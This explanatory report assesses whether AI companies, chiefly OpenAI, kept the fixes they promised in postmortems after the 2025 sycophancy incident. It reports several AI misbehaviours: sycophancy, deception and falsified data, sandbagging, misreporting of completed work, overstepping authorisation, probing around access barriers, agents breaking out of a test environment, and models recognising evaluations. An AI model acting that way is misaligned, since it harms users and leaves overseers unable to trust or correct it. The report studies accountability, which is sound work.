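# Whether AI companies kept the promises they made after incidents

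## What counts as keeping a promise made after an incident

A postmortem is a written account of how a failure happened, why it happened, and what the people responsible will change. Software companies have long written postmortems for their own engineers. AI companies now publish them after failures that the public noticed, often ending with a list of changes. Each specific change that a company promises so that the failure does not happen again is a remedial commitment.

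OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published such a list in May 2025, after an update made its chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of the truth or their own good. That same month xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made three promises after an unapproved change to the instructions of its chatbot Grok. Anthropic followed in September 2025 with an explanation of why its Claude models had been giving worse answers than usual. Replit, whose service lets people build software by instructing an AI, has made similar promises. These promises are hard to check because each company chooses the wording of its own and holds most of the evidence.

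### Where the lists come from

Ending a postmortem with follow-up actions is a practice from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's handbook on the subject, includes follow-up actions in its definition of a postmortem. Their stated aim is to make a repeat of the incident less likely or less damaging. Google's engineers also write postmortems without blaming individuals, a practice that began in healthcare and avionics. The reasoning is that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes.

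Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, drew on thousands of Google postmortems and named lack of follow-up as the most common shortcoming. They recommend giving every action item an owner and a priority, tracking how long it stays open, and wording it so that a reader can tell when the work is finished. A reminder for engineers to check database changes before making them has no end point, but the work of adding an automatic check is finished once the check runs before every change.

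The lists of fixes that AI companies publish after incidents lack most of these details. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), no item has a named owner or a deadline. Both companies may well track these things internally, but outsiders can judge only by the published wording.

Some technical terms recur in those sentences. A harness is the software around a language model (prompts, memory handling, default settings) that makes it a public product. It includes the system prompt, the operator's instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. A system prompt can be changed quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI used a new one as a stopgap during the roughly one day it took to return to the older model. An evaluation is a repeatable test of a model's ability or behaviour, scored by people or software.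 In an A/B test, the company gives some users a new version and others the old one, then compares their reactions.

A staged release gives a new version to a small group before everyone else gets it. Anthropic calls the first groups to receive it "canary" groups. In an opt-in alpha phase, volunteers test an unfinished version before release. A launch-blocking problem stops a release until someone resolves it.

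### Four kinds of commitment

Promises made after incidents differ most in what evidence would show they were kept. The simplest case is a promise to publish a document. IT-Online, a technology news site, quoted xAI's promise to put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public website that stores files and their history of changes. Anyone can check whether the file is there. It takes more work to check whether xAI keeps the file up to date and whether the file matches what Grok actually runs.

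Companies also change documents after publishing them, sometimes without notice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. In nine cases, a developer had replaced a file with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label. For eight revisions, the developer gave some account of what it had changed. Those accounts did not clearly identify 252 of the 392 material changes, including 118 that they did not point to at all. The exact shares are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and one human judged the disputes. Even so, a promise to publish has to name a version and a date before anyone can check it properly.

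When a company promises a product feature, such as a parental control or a separate database for testing, users can check it themselves by switching it on and trying to defeat it. The feature's reach usually needs more careful checking, because even after a launch announcement the company may offer it only to paying customers, leave it off by default, or drop it a year later.

Promises about internal procedures are much harder to verify. Examples include OpenAI's promise to treat bad model behaviour as a reason to stop a launch and xAI's promise of extra checks on changes to Grok's prompt. Proof would come from review logs, minutes and staff testimony, but outsiders at best see indirect evidence, such as a delayed release with a stated reason, a test result in the technical document that accompanies a new model, or an auditor's report. Some procedures also apply only when a particular problem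 arises, so if no flawed model ever reaches a launch review, nobody learns whether the review would have stopped it.

The remaining kind of promise is an outcome, meaning that some event will not happen or will happen less often. One clear counterexample breaks a promise of "never", but no period of good behaviour can prove that the promise will hold. Companies often promise a procedure and an outcome together. In the statement that IT-Online quoted, xAI promised checks "to ensure that xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review". If an employee later did so anyway, the outcome would have failed, but xAI might still have installed the checks, so the two need to be assessed separately.

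### What the wording commits a company to

Zhu ranks commitment language by strength. "Must", "will" and "commit to" rank highest, along with plain statements of present practice. "Intend", "aim" and "expect" rank second, "may", "could" and "consider" third, and recommendations last. The ranking doesn't include "we plan to", but in ordinary English it belongs with "intend" because it describes what the company intended when it wrote the statement, and a company can change its plans without having lied.

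OpenAI's May 2025 list contains promises of different strengths. On blocking launches, the company wrote "we commit to". On the volunteer test phase, it wrote "In some cases, we plan on introducing" one. "Plan on" is weaker than "commit to", and "in some cases" means that a single trial would satisfy the promise and skipping the trial for any particular launch would not breach it. On telling users about updates, OpenAI first promised to communicate proactively, "whether 'subtle' or not", but a few paragraphs later said it would "try to" communicate subtle changes. Strict and lenient readers could therefore cite the same document for different verdicts on whether OpenAI kept its promises.

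Tense also matters, because it separates reports of finished work from promises. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had developed more sensitive evaluations, which is a report, and that it "will run them continuously" on the systems serving customers, which is a promise. The company also said it would keep improving the evaluations, but that promise has no end point, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking it. In a companion workbook, Google's engineers fault a sample postmortem for similar wording in action items built on "Improve" and "Make better", because nobody can measure whether those items succeeded.

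Political scientists who study election promises put less weight on the verb. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) examined 18,743 pledges in twelve countries and accepted "we support" alongside "we will", provided that the party backed the action unequivocally. It also required pledges to be testable. A vow to ensure that government shows respect for families doesn't qualify, however firm its verb, because no evidence could settle whether it was kept. Both approaches are useful for judging AI companies' promises, since a promise can be broken only if it is testable, and the strength of its verb determines how far a company must fall short to break it.

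Thomson and colleagues simply discarded the untestable sentences, an approach that would suit postmortems badly. *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?* (2021) reports experiments with about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Denmark, and finds that voters treat a statement as a promise if it seems sincere and realistic, whether or not anyone can check it. Customers reading a postmortem plausibly do the same. A vague assurance still earns some trust, so it should stay on the list, labeled as vague.

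Companies can also soften a commitment later, so the fair standard is the wording on the day of the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of xAI's safety framework and found that, between February and August 2025, xAI had replaced "would" with discretionary language in several places.

### The four verdicts

Follow-through means evidence that a company made a change it promised and that the change is still in force. The verdicts depend on how much of this evidence there is.

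| Verdict | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Kept | The company made the promised change, and it was still in force at the latest date anyone could check |
| Partly kept | The company made a change that was narrower, later or shorter-lived than the one it promised |
| Not kept | The change is missing where the promise required it, or the company withdrew it |
| Cannot be checked | Nothing public settles the matter, or the wording leaves nothing to test |

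The first three resemble the scale of "fully", "partially" and "not" fulfilled that Thomson and colleagues used. In a test on 40 pledges, pairs of their researchers agreed on 93% of those verdicts. Agreement between pairs averaged only 74% on which statements in a manifesto were pledges at all. The 93% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers were given the relevant evidence and did not have to search for it. Even so, much of the disagreement over broken promises probably starts with disagreement about what was promised.

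The fourth verdict is more contentious. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators and gave a zero wherever they found insufficient public evidence. The average score was 53%. For protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The researchers concede that a company may comply without showing it, and that security can be a legitimate reason to disclose little about protective measures. Their rule is still defensible because it puts the burden of proof on the company that made the public promise and gives that company a motive to disclose.

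For a verdict on a single promise, though, a score of zero could mean either that the company did not do what it promised or that it did not show that it had. Only the first is a broken promise. The label "cannot be checked" separates the two cases, but it treats a company that stays silent more leniently than one that admits a lapse. A promise with this label should therefore get no credit in a tally of promises kept. A better solution, which Wang and colleagues recommend, is for the commitment itself to specify what evidence would show that the company had fulfilled it.

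### Ranking the evidence

The strongest evidence that a company kept its promise is a public record that a second person can open and reread, such as a dated file, a version history or a court filing. An outside test comes next. It is independent of the company, but it covers one version on one day, and testers can make mistakes or ask the wrong questions. The company's own later statement that it has done what it promised ranks third and deserves caution. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how the AI laboratories define what safety means, evaluate themselves and interpret the results, and it finds no external verification of their voluntary commitments. Silence comes last. Zhu stresses that it is evidence about what outsiders can see, not about motive.

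Applying the order takes some judgment. A company's web page shows whether it kept a promise to publish something, but if the page describes an internal review, it is still only the company's word about that review. For a claim about how a product behaves, a good outside test can be better evidence than any document. A company's statement against its own interest is also more credible than one in its favour, so there was little reason to doubt OpenAI when it admitted that its launch process had included no specific evaluation for sycophancy.

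### Repeats and quiet months

A recurrence is a later failure that the promised change was meant to prevent or to catch sooner. It is a poor test of whether a promise was kept, because a company can do the promised work and still have a similar failure. Google's workbook describes an outage in which maintenance software treated an empty list of machines as a list of every machine, and within minutes erased the disks of an entire class of servers around the world. Engineers spent weeks adding safeguards. Three years later a similar incident took some of those servers out of service again, but by Google's account the earlier fixes had greatly reduced the reach and speed of the second failure.

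A new failure can also have a different cause from the one the company fixed. Lunney and colleagues quote a colleague's remark that incidents seldom repeat but sometimes "rhyme". A recurrence therefore shows that a company broke its promise only if it promised that the failure would not happen again, or if the account of the new incident shows that the promised safeguard was absent. In other cases, a recurrence is a reason to investigate further whether the company kept its promise.

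Quiet proves even less, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that a failure has a 10% chance of recurring in any month, that a promised fix would halve this to 5%, and that the months are independent. The chance of six quiet months in a row is then

- with the fix: 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74
- without it: 0.90⁶ ≈ 0.53

The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another, is 0.74 / 0.53, or about 1.4. An observer who began at even odds on whether the company had made the fix would move to about 58%. Even a fix that cut the monthly chance to zero would raise the ratio only to 1.9, because six quiet months had a 53% chance of happening without any fix. With a fix that cut the monthly chance to 5%, it would take 43 quiet months to reach a ratio of ten, and few AI products stay the same for that long.

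The probability of at least one repeat within the six months would be 26% with the fix and 47% without it. Seeing a repeat is therefore 1.8 times as likely without the fix, and would lower the same observer's probability that the fix was made from 50% to 36%, which is well short of proof that it wasn't.

The arithmetic also works only if someone notices every failure. Anthropic dates the first of its three bugs to August 5, 2025, but began investigating only in late August, after weeks in which complaints were hard to distinguish from normal feedback. An outsider counting days without a known failure that month would have included some days when the product was already failing.

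## OpenAI's promise to let bad model behaviour block a launch

OpenAI made its promises of May 2025 after an update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, sometimes dangerously. The company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By the end of the weekend, users were complaining about its absurd flattery. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Other answers were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly.

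Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an older version of the model from late March. That version had the same fault in a milder form. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst of the flattery, but hundreds of millions of people a day kept using a model that was still sycophantic.

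### How the flattery got in

OpenAI updates a model by training it further. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, OpenAI rates them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Each source of ratings is called a reward signal. OpenAI uses several (whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it) and decides how much weight to give each.

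For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. Two changes each give user approval another 20% of the total weight, starting from zero. With either change alone, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58, so an engineer who tested them separately would have seen nothing wrong. With both, user approval has 40% of the weight and the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64.

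OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, came out a few days before the longer one and was simpler: the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries much the same thing. The longer account is more useful because it explains why testing the components separately didn't help.

### Why the review let it through

Before a launch, OpenAI ran the new model through fixed sets of test questions, had experienced staff spot-check it by chatting with it (the company calls these "vibe checks"), ran safety evaluations, and finished with a small A/B test. The evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but it used those tests "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly".

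The April update, known internally as HH, did well on the test questions and in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it the next day. How often users returned had by then become an important measure for the team that runs ChatGPT.

Accounts of the spot checks differ. OpenAI said that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some worried about a change in tone and style and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH off. According to the Times, the team objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and that its validation of the user was over the top. Three employees said that the team had opened an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article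 gives no date for the channel but places it before the decision to launch.

The difference matters for judging the promises that followed. If the testers were only vaguely uneasy, OpenAI mainly lacked a good test, but if they had already named the problem, it lacked a rule that gave their objection any force. The company launched the model, citing positive signals from users who had tried it, and a week later said that decision was wrong.

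### What OpenAI promised on May 2

Three of the promises concern how OpenAI decides whether to launch a model. The central one was to "formally consider behavior issues—such as hallucination, deception, reliability, and personality—as blocking concerns". OpenAI committed to stopping launches based on rough measurements or human judgment, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, and that spot checks "should be valued more in final decision-making". Its other promises included a volunteer test phase and better notice of updates.

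The easier part of OpenAI's central promise is a change of procedure that adds behaviour to the list of things that can stop a launch. It is harder to stop a launch because experienced staff dislike a model that users love, since the company would be giving up something it wants on evidence that nobody can quantify. That harder part would have changed the outcome in April, at least if OpenAI had no sycophancy test to consult.

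The shorter account contained other promises, most of them loosely worded. OpenAI kept a specific one, that users would be able to choose from several default personalities. By November 2025 the options included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI also promised to revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction weighs heavily, but only someone with access to the training process could check whether it did.

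### The sycophancy tests

Three months after the rollback, the Georgetown Law brief, written by former government technologists, concluded that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether the company had made its fixes. OpenAI had published no technical details and arranged no independent verification. Eight days later it released GPT-5 and the model's system card, OpenAI's name for its technical document.

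OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two kinds of sycophancy measurement. First, OpenAI gave each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and could prompt a flattering reply, then scored the replies, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. Second, it checked a random sample of replies to real users from early A/B tests of gpt-5-main, the faster of the two principal GPT-5 models. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The table shows the fixed-test scores beside the card's results on deception, which here means replies that misrepresent what the model did or reasoned.

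| Test (lower is better) | Older model | GPT-5 model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, fixed messages | GPT-4o: 0.145 | gpt-5-main: 0.052; gpt-5-thinking: 0.040 |
| Deception in coding tasks that can't be completed | o3: 0.47 | gpt-5-thinking: 0.17 |
| Deception when browsing tools are broken | o3: 0.61 | gpt-5-thinking: 0.11 |
| Deception about an image that is missing | o3: 0.87 | gpt-5-thinking: 0.09 |

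The improvement in sycophancy is large, but the comparison is with GPT-4o, a model already known for flattery. The percentages from live traffic are relative, so they don't show how common sycophancy was before. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. That is a sensible way to correct the fault, but it makes a good result less informative, because a model can learn to avoid what the grader penalises and keep what it misses, much as GPT-4o had learned to flatter from training on thumbs-up clicks. The section doesn't make clear whether the same grader produced the published results.

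An outsider can't rerun the test from the card either, because the sycophancy section omits the messages and the scoring instructions. A week earlier, Georgetown Law had pointed out that at least two sycophancy test sets were already public, including one from Anthropic, which had developed an evaluation for the problem in 2022. A score on a public set would have let others check OpenAI's result and compare its models with competitors' models.

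Still, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, and it had results from such evaluations on the day it launched GPT-5. On the company's own evidence, it had kept the promise as of August 2025. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI was still running the tests a year later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which OpenAI published on September 3, 2026, reports no sycophancy score in its sections on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. The missing score doesn't break the promise, because OpenAI promised to run the tests but not to publish the results every time.

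### Emotional reliance and mental health

OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the April update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. It acknowledged risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance on the chatbot. The company had been researching emotional reliance before April but had not yet made that work part of its launch process. In the GPT-5 card, it said these problems were hard to measure because they were serious but apparently rare, and that clinicians were advising it on definitions and test methods.

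OpenAI published the first results on October 27 in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, and it reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. OpenAI created new evaluation sets for this update, including one for emotional reliance, and used them to compare the August 15 version of the model with the one it launched on October 3, more than three weeks before it published the scores.

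Outside testers also found progress in GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition, but it couldn't pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but was still weak in responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Neither group measured sycophancy itself, but both tested the situations in which it does the most damage, without having to rely on OpenAI's scoring.

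By September 2026 OpenAI had a test for long conversations. For the GPT-6 Astra card, software played adversarial users in extended exchanges about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and OpenAI measured the share of the model's messages that complied with its safety policies. Earlier versions checked only the final reply. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. These tests cover much of what went wrong in April 2025, but the results don't show what score would have been bad enough to delay the model.

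### Whether a bad score could stop a launch

Before April 2025, OpenAI already had tests for deception and hallucination, but it says it mostly used them to track progress. New deception scores in a later system card are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had started letting bad results block a launch, because it could have produced the same scores without changing its rule.

The GPT-5 launch couldn't show whether OpenAI would let bad behaviour block a release. The model was better than its predecessors on most of what the May promise named, so a company would have launched it with or without a strict rule. Besides the drops in sycophancy and deception, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main made 26% fewer errors per factual claim than GPT-4o, and that gpt-5-thinking made 65% fewer than o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model.

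GPT-5 did get worse on some tests, and OpenAI still released it on schedule. In OpenAI's tests of forbidden content, gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and on sexual exploitation, though researchers who read the exploitation failures judged them to be of low severity. The model also got worse at obeying the operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. OpenAI published these regressions and promised to follow up. Forbidden content isn't on the May list of behaviours, so the launch didn't break the promise, although a model that is easier to talk out of its instructions is arguably less reliable. A worse score therefore didn't block a launch automatically, and someone at OpenAI decided how much it mattered.

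Deception is on the list, and Apollo Research, an outside laboratory, found some in GPT-5 before its release. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a model that would submit falsified measurements to auditors, break explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately do badly on tests to avoid losing abilities. It did these things less often than o3, and OpenAI released it. It would be unreasonable to read the May promise as a ban on releasing any model that ever deceives, since no known model would pass. But if some deception is acceptable, what the promise requires depends on how much is allowed and who decides. Georgetown's open questions about the April update included what score it had needed for release and who had approved it.

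### The weight of the testers' judgment

Outsiders cannot verify whether OpenAI has kept its promise to value spot checks more, because they would need the record of a launch meeting at which the testers' judgment conflicted with the quantitative results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and reconstructed the April decision in some detail, but their article doesn't describe what part the testers played in approving GPT-5.

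Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

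None of this proves that anyone overruled a tester, since a company can pursue growth and still listen to its staff. But OpenAI had chosen the April update partly because it brought people back every day, and five months after promising to be wary of such numbers, it had made one of them a company goal. No public evidence shows whether its promise to let bad behaviour block a launch held under that kind of pressure.

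### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The first publicly known case of OpenAI calling off a release because of a model's behaviour came sixteen months after the promise. On September 28, 2026, the company said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, describes internal tests that found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without checking back.

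Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for how it reported its work to the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the company was giving up a model that had become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is done. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

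OpenAI appears to have made the opposite choice from April 2025. Both times, it had a model that was more capable and in some ways more useful but had reason to dislike how it behaved, and this time it held the model back because of that behaviour. The May 2025 list explicitly included deception, and overstepping a user's instructions fits under reliability. Holding the model back was also a sacrifice, because OpenAI had planned to build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, and the announcement came just before its annual developer conference.

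However, the evidence in the two cases was different. In April 2025, the testers' concerns rested only on an impression, and the measurements looked good. In September 2026, according to press reports, the case against GPT-6.1 Astra rested on test results, which showed more deception than before. Stopping a launch over a bad deception test is the easier part of the May promise. No case has become public that would show whether OpenAI would also stop a launch because its testers felt uneasy, even though every measurement looked fine.

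### The 2025 rule or a later one

Neither press account of the shelving mentions the May 2025 promise, and the public evidence points more towards rules from the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing. It says in *Path to Astra* that it restarted a large training run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The GPT-6 Astra card describes "new blocking alignment evaluations", which a model has to pass before most employees may use it as a coding agent. Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers and users intend.

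The card describes the August 2026 blocking tests as "new", but it isn't obvious what was new about them if bad behaviour had been able to block a launch since May 2025. The most likely difference is the stage at which they apply. The 2025 promise covered public releases, and the 2026 tests come before wide use inside the company. But it is also possible that OpenAI's behaviour tests had not been blocking anything until then. The card's wording fits both explanations.

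Jain's reference to "scope and authorisation" also reflects OpenAI's testing in 2026. A few weeks earlier, the alignment section of the Astra card had covered whether models stayed within those limits. One test measured how often a model looked for a way around a barrier, such as a denied-access message. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. In another test, which tracked misleading reports about coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times that of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore had a recent baseline for judging whether GPT-6 Astra's successor behaved worse.

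The timing makes it even harder to credit the older rule for OpenAI's decision to hold the model back. That September, Altman had publicly joined calls to slow AI development, and OpenAI was explaining a series of security incidents. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been very hard to defend that month, regardless of any promise in an earlier postmortem. The evidence that OpenAI was following the rule would be stronger if it had held back a model in a month without this pressure, over a fault that nobody outside the company was worried about.

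OpenAI still deserves some credit, even though a newer rule may have led it to stop the launch. It promised to let deception stop a launch, and deception helped to stop one. People who rely on such a promise care more about whether the bad model reaches them than about which internal document OpenAI used to block it. The promise to treat behaviour as a blocking concern was partly kept. The change that outsiders can see came later than the promise and covers less. It applies to deception and overreach in a model that carries out tasks, and there is no public case of OpenAI stopping a launch over personality, the fault that led to the promise.

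### Where the bar might be

OpenAI has not said what score would have allowed it to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its decisions suggest that it gives a lot of weight to how a model compares with its predecessor. It released GPT-5, which deceived less than o3, and GPT-6 Astra, which deceived less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which deceived more than its predecessor. Three decisions are too few to establish a rule, and OpenAI has accepted worse results on other measures. It released GPT-6 Astra while reporting that the model's written reasoning had become less useful for catching misbehaviour.

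Comparing each model with the previous one would have caught the April 2025 update if someone had measured sycophancy, because the update was more sycophantic than the version before it. But this standard would also let through a model that behaves badly, as long as the last one behaved worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which it appeared to have internet access. When the instructions didn't specify whether it could use the internet, the model misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. With more explicit instructions, the number fell to 2 of 500. OpenAI published these results in the card and launched the model.

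Any bar of this kind also depends on models behaving in tests as they do in use. When Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo warned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. It also found that, at the highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in about half of all samples. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, a rule that blocks launches on bad scores won't stop its release. Human judgment is supposed to help in such cases, so it is unfortunate that the promise about spot checks is so hard to verify.

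### What came after GPT-6.1

OpenAI said in September that it would look for the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends. On November 17, 2026, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a model for complex professional work that is more efficient and follows users' directions more closely when it makes slides, documents and spreadsheets. In that article, Bloomberg does not say whether OpenAI built the model from GPT-6.1 Astra, and gives no results for deception or for staying within scope.

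GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public under that name, and the delay before the next version lasted about seven weeks. The block worked if OpenAI used that time to correct the faults, but it was closer to a postponement if OpenAI released much the same model with a new number and tighter controls. Comparing the two versions' scores on the same deception and scope tests would show which happened.

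## OpenAI's promises of volunteer testing and notice of changes

ChatGPT's users could see for themselves whether OpenAI kept two other promises from May 2, 2025. The company planned to let volunteers try some new models before launch. It also said it would tell users about every update to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not, and explain the known limitations. OpenAI made both promises in response to how it had released the flattering GPT-4o update that April. It admitted that it hadn't announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information.

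### The search for a volunteer test

OpenAI meant the opt-in alpha phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. An A/B test doesn't qualify, because the company chooses the participants and mostly learns from their clicks and habits. Early access for paying customers doesn't qualify either if OpenAI has already decided to release the product and is only choosing who gets it first. A developer preview has a different purpose, which is to let programmers build on a model. In April, the A/B test showed only that users liked the new version, while volunteers looking for faults could have told OpenAI that it flattered them.

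OpenAI already knew how to run such a test. TestingCatalog, a site that looks for unreleased features in apps, described preparations for a 2024 test of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in *Here is what to expect from the limited alpha*. Users would accept an invitation in the app and could then switch between the new voice mode and the old one. OpenAI would record audio and video for evaluation and training.

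OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, its running list of product changes, include no comparable test of a chat model's behaviour between May 8, 2025 and October 30, 2026. There is also none in its *Model Release Notes*, a separate log for models, up to the entry of August 18, 2026, or in the November 10–13 entries of *Mga note ng pag-release*, a partly Filipino edition of its newer release notes. Several programmes come close to such a test.

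| Date | What OpenAI offered | Who could use it | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A preview of Pulse, a daily personal briefing | Pro subscribers | Paid early access to a feature |
| November 2025 | A temporary early-access switch for GPT-5.1 | Business and university customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans | Other customers were already getting the model |
| January 2026 | Health, a space for medical questions and records | A small group of early users, with a waitlist for others | A test of a product, with no new model named |
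| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations | A staged release with no call for volunteers |

ChatGPT Health is the closest match to the promise of volunteer testing. People could ask to join, OpenAI said it wanted to learn from the early users, and it credited their feedback when it began a wider release in July 2026. Health would satisfy the promise if the promise covered any new part of ChatGPT. But OpenAI made the promise in a list of changes to how it reviews models, after a failure in a model's personality, and the Health testers were trying a feature for connecting their medical records.

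OpenAI also cited "early testers" when it released GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, without explaining who they were or whether they had volunteered. It had already cited early testers of GPT-4o in March 2025, before it made the promise, so the phrase is poor evidence that it added a testing phase. A list of "alpha models" appeared in ChatGPT in September 2025, apparently by accident. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* (2025) reports that the list quickly disappeared.

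OpenAI is unlikely to have held a large alpha test of a chat model in those eighteen months, because an open call for volunteers would probably have left some public trace. It could still have invited a few users privately. Even if it held no test, a breach would be hard to show, because the hedged wording set no deadline. OpenAI could say that it still has the plan and is waiting for a suitable case. A few days earlier, OpenAI had promised more ways for users to test models before deployment. That promise lacked the hedge "in some cases", but it also had no number or date. The verdict on the alpha phase is "cannot be checked", and OpenAI gets no credit for it.

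### What the release notes tell users

The promise to give notice of changes is easier to test, because it can be checked against the notes OpenAI publishes. Before the promise, those notes contained little detail. In August 2024, OpenAI introduced a GPT-4o update with the joke "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and explained that it didn't yet have a good way to describe how the answers differed. That November, it announced a GPT-4o mini update in one sentence, which covered who would get the new version but not what had changed. Its note on the flattering update of April 2025 described subtle changes that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations, which gave users little warning of the flattery.

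The notes improved after the promise. Ten days later, OpenAI announced even a small adjustment to GPT-4o's instructions, made so that it would call the image tool when users wanted a picture. Between January and October 2026, OpenAI announced at least nine changes to the models that handle everyday chats, and most of the notes describe behaviour that users could check. In the March 16 note, for example, OpenAI promised fewer teasing phrases like "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers.

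But users have to read both logs to find everything OpenAI announced. The model log omits GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and the June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, all of which are in the general log. Other news appears only in the model log. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI wrote there that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, after automated monitoring detected more flagged content. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers, but had not announced it in either log. So OpenAI had apparently released an update without notice, and disclosed it only when withdrawing it, about a month after promising to announce even subtle updates.

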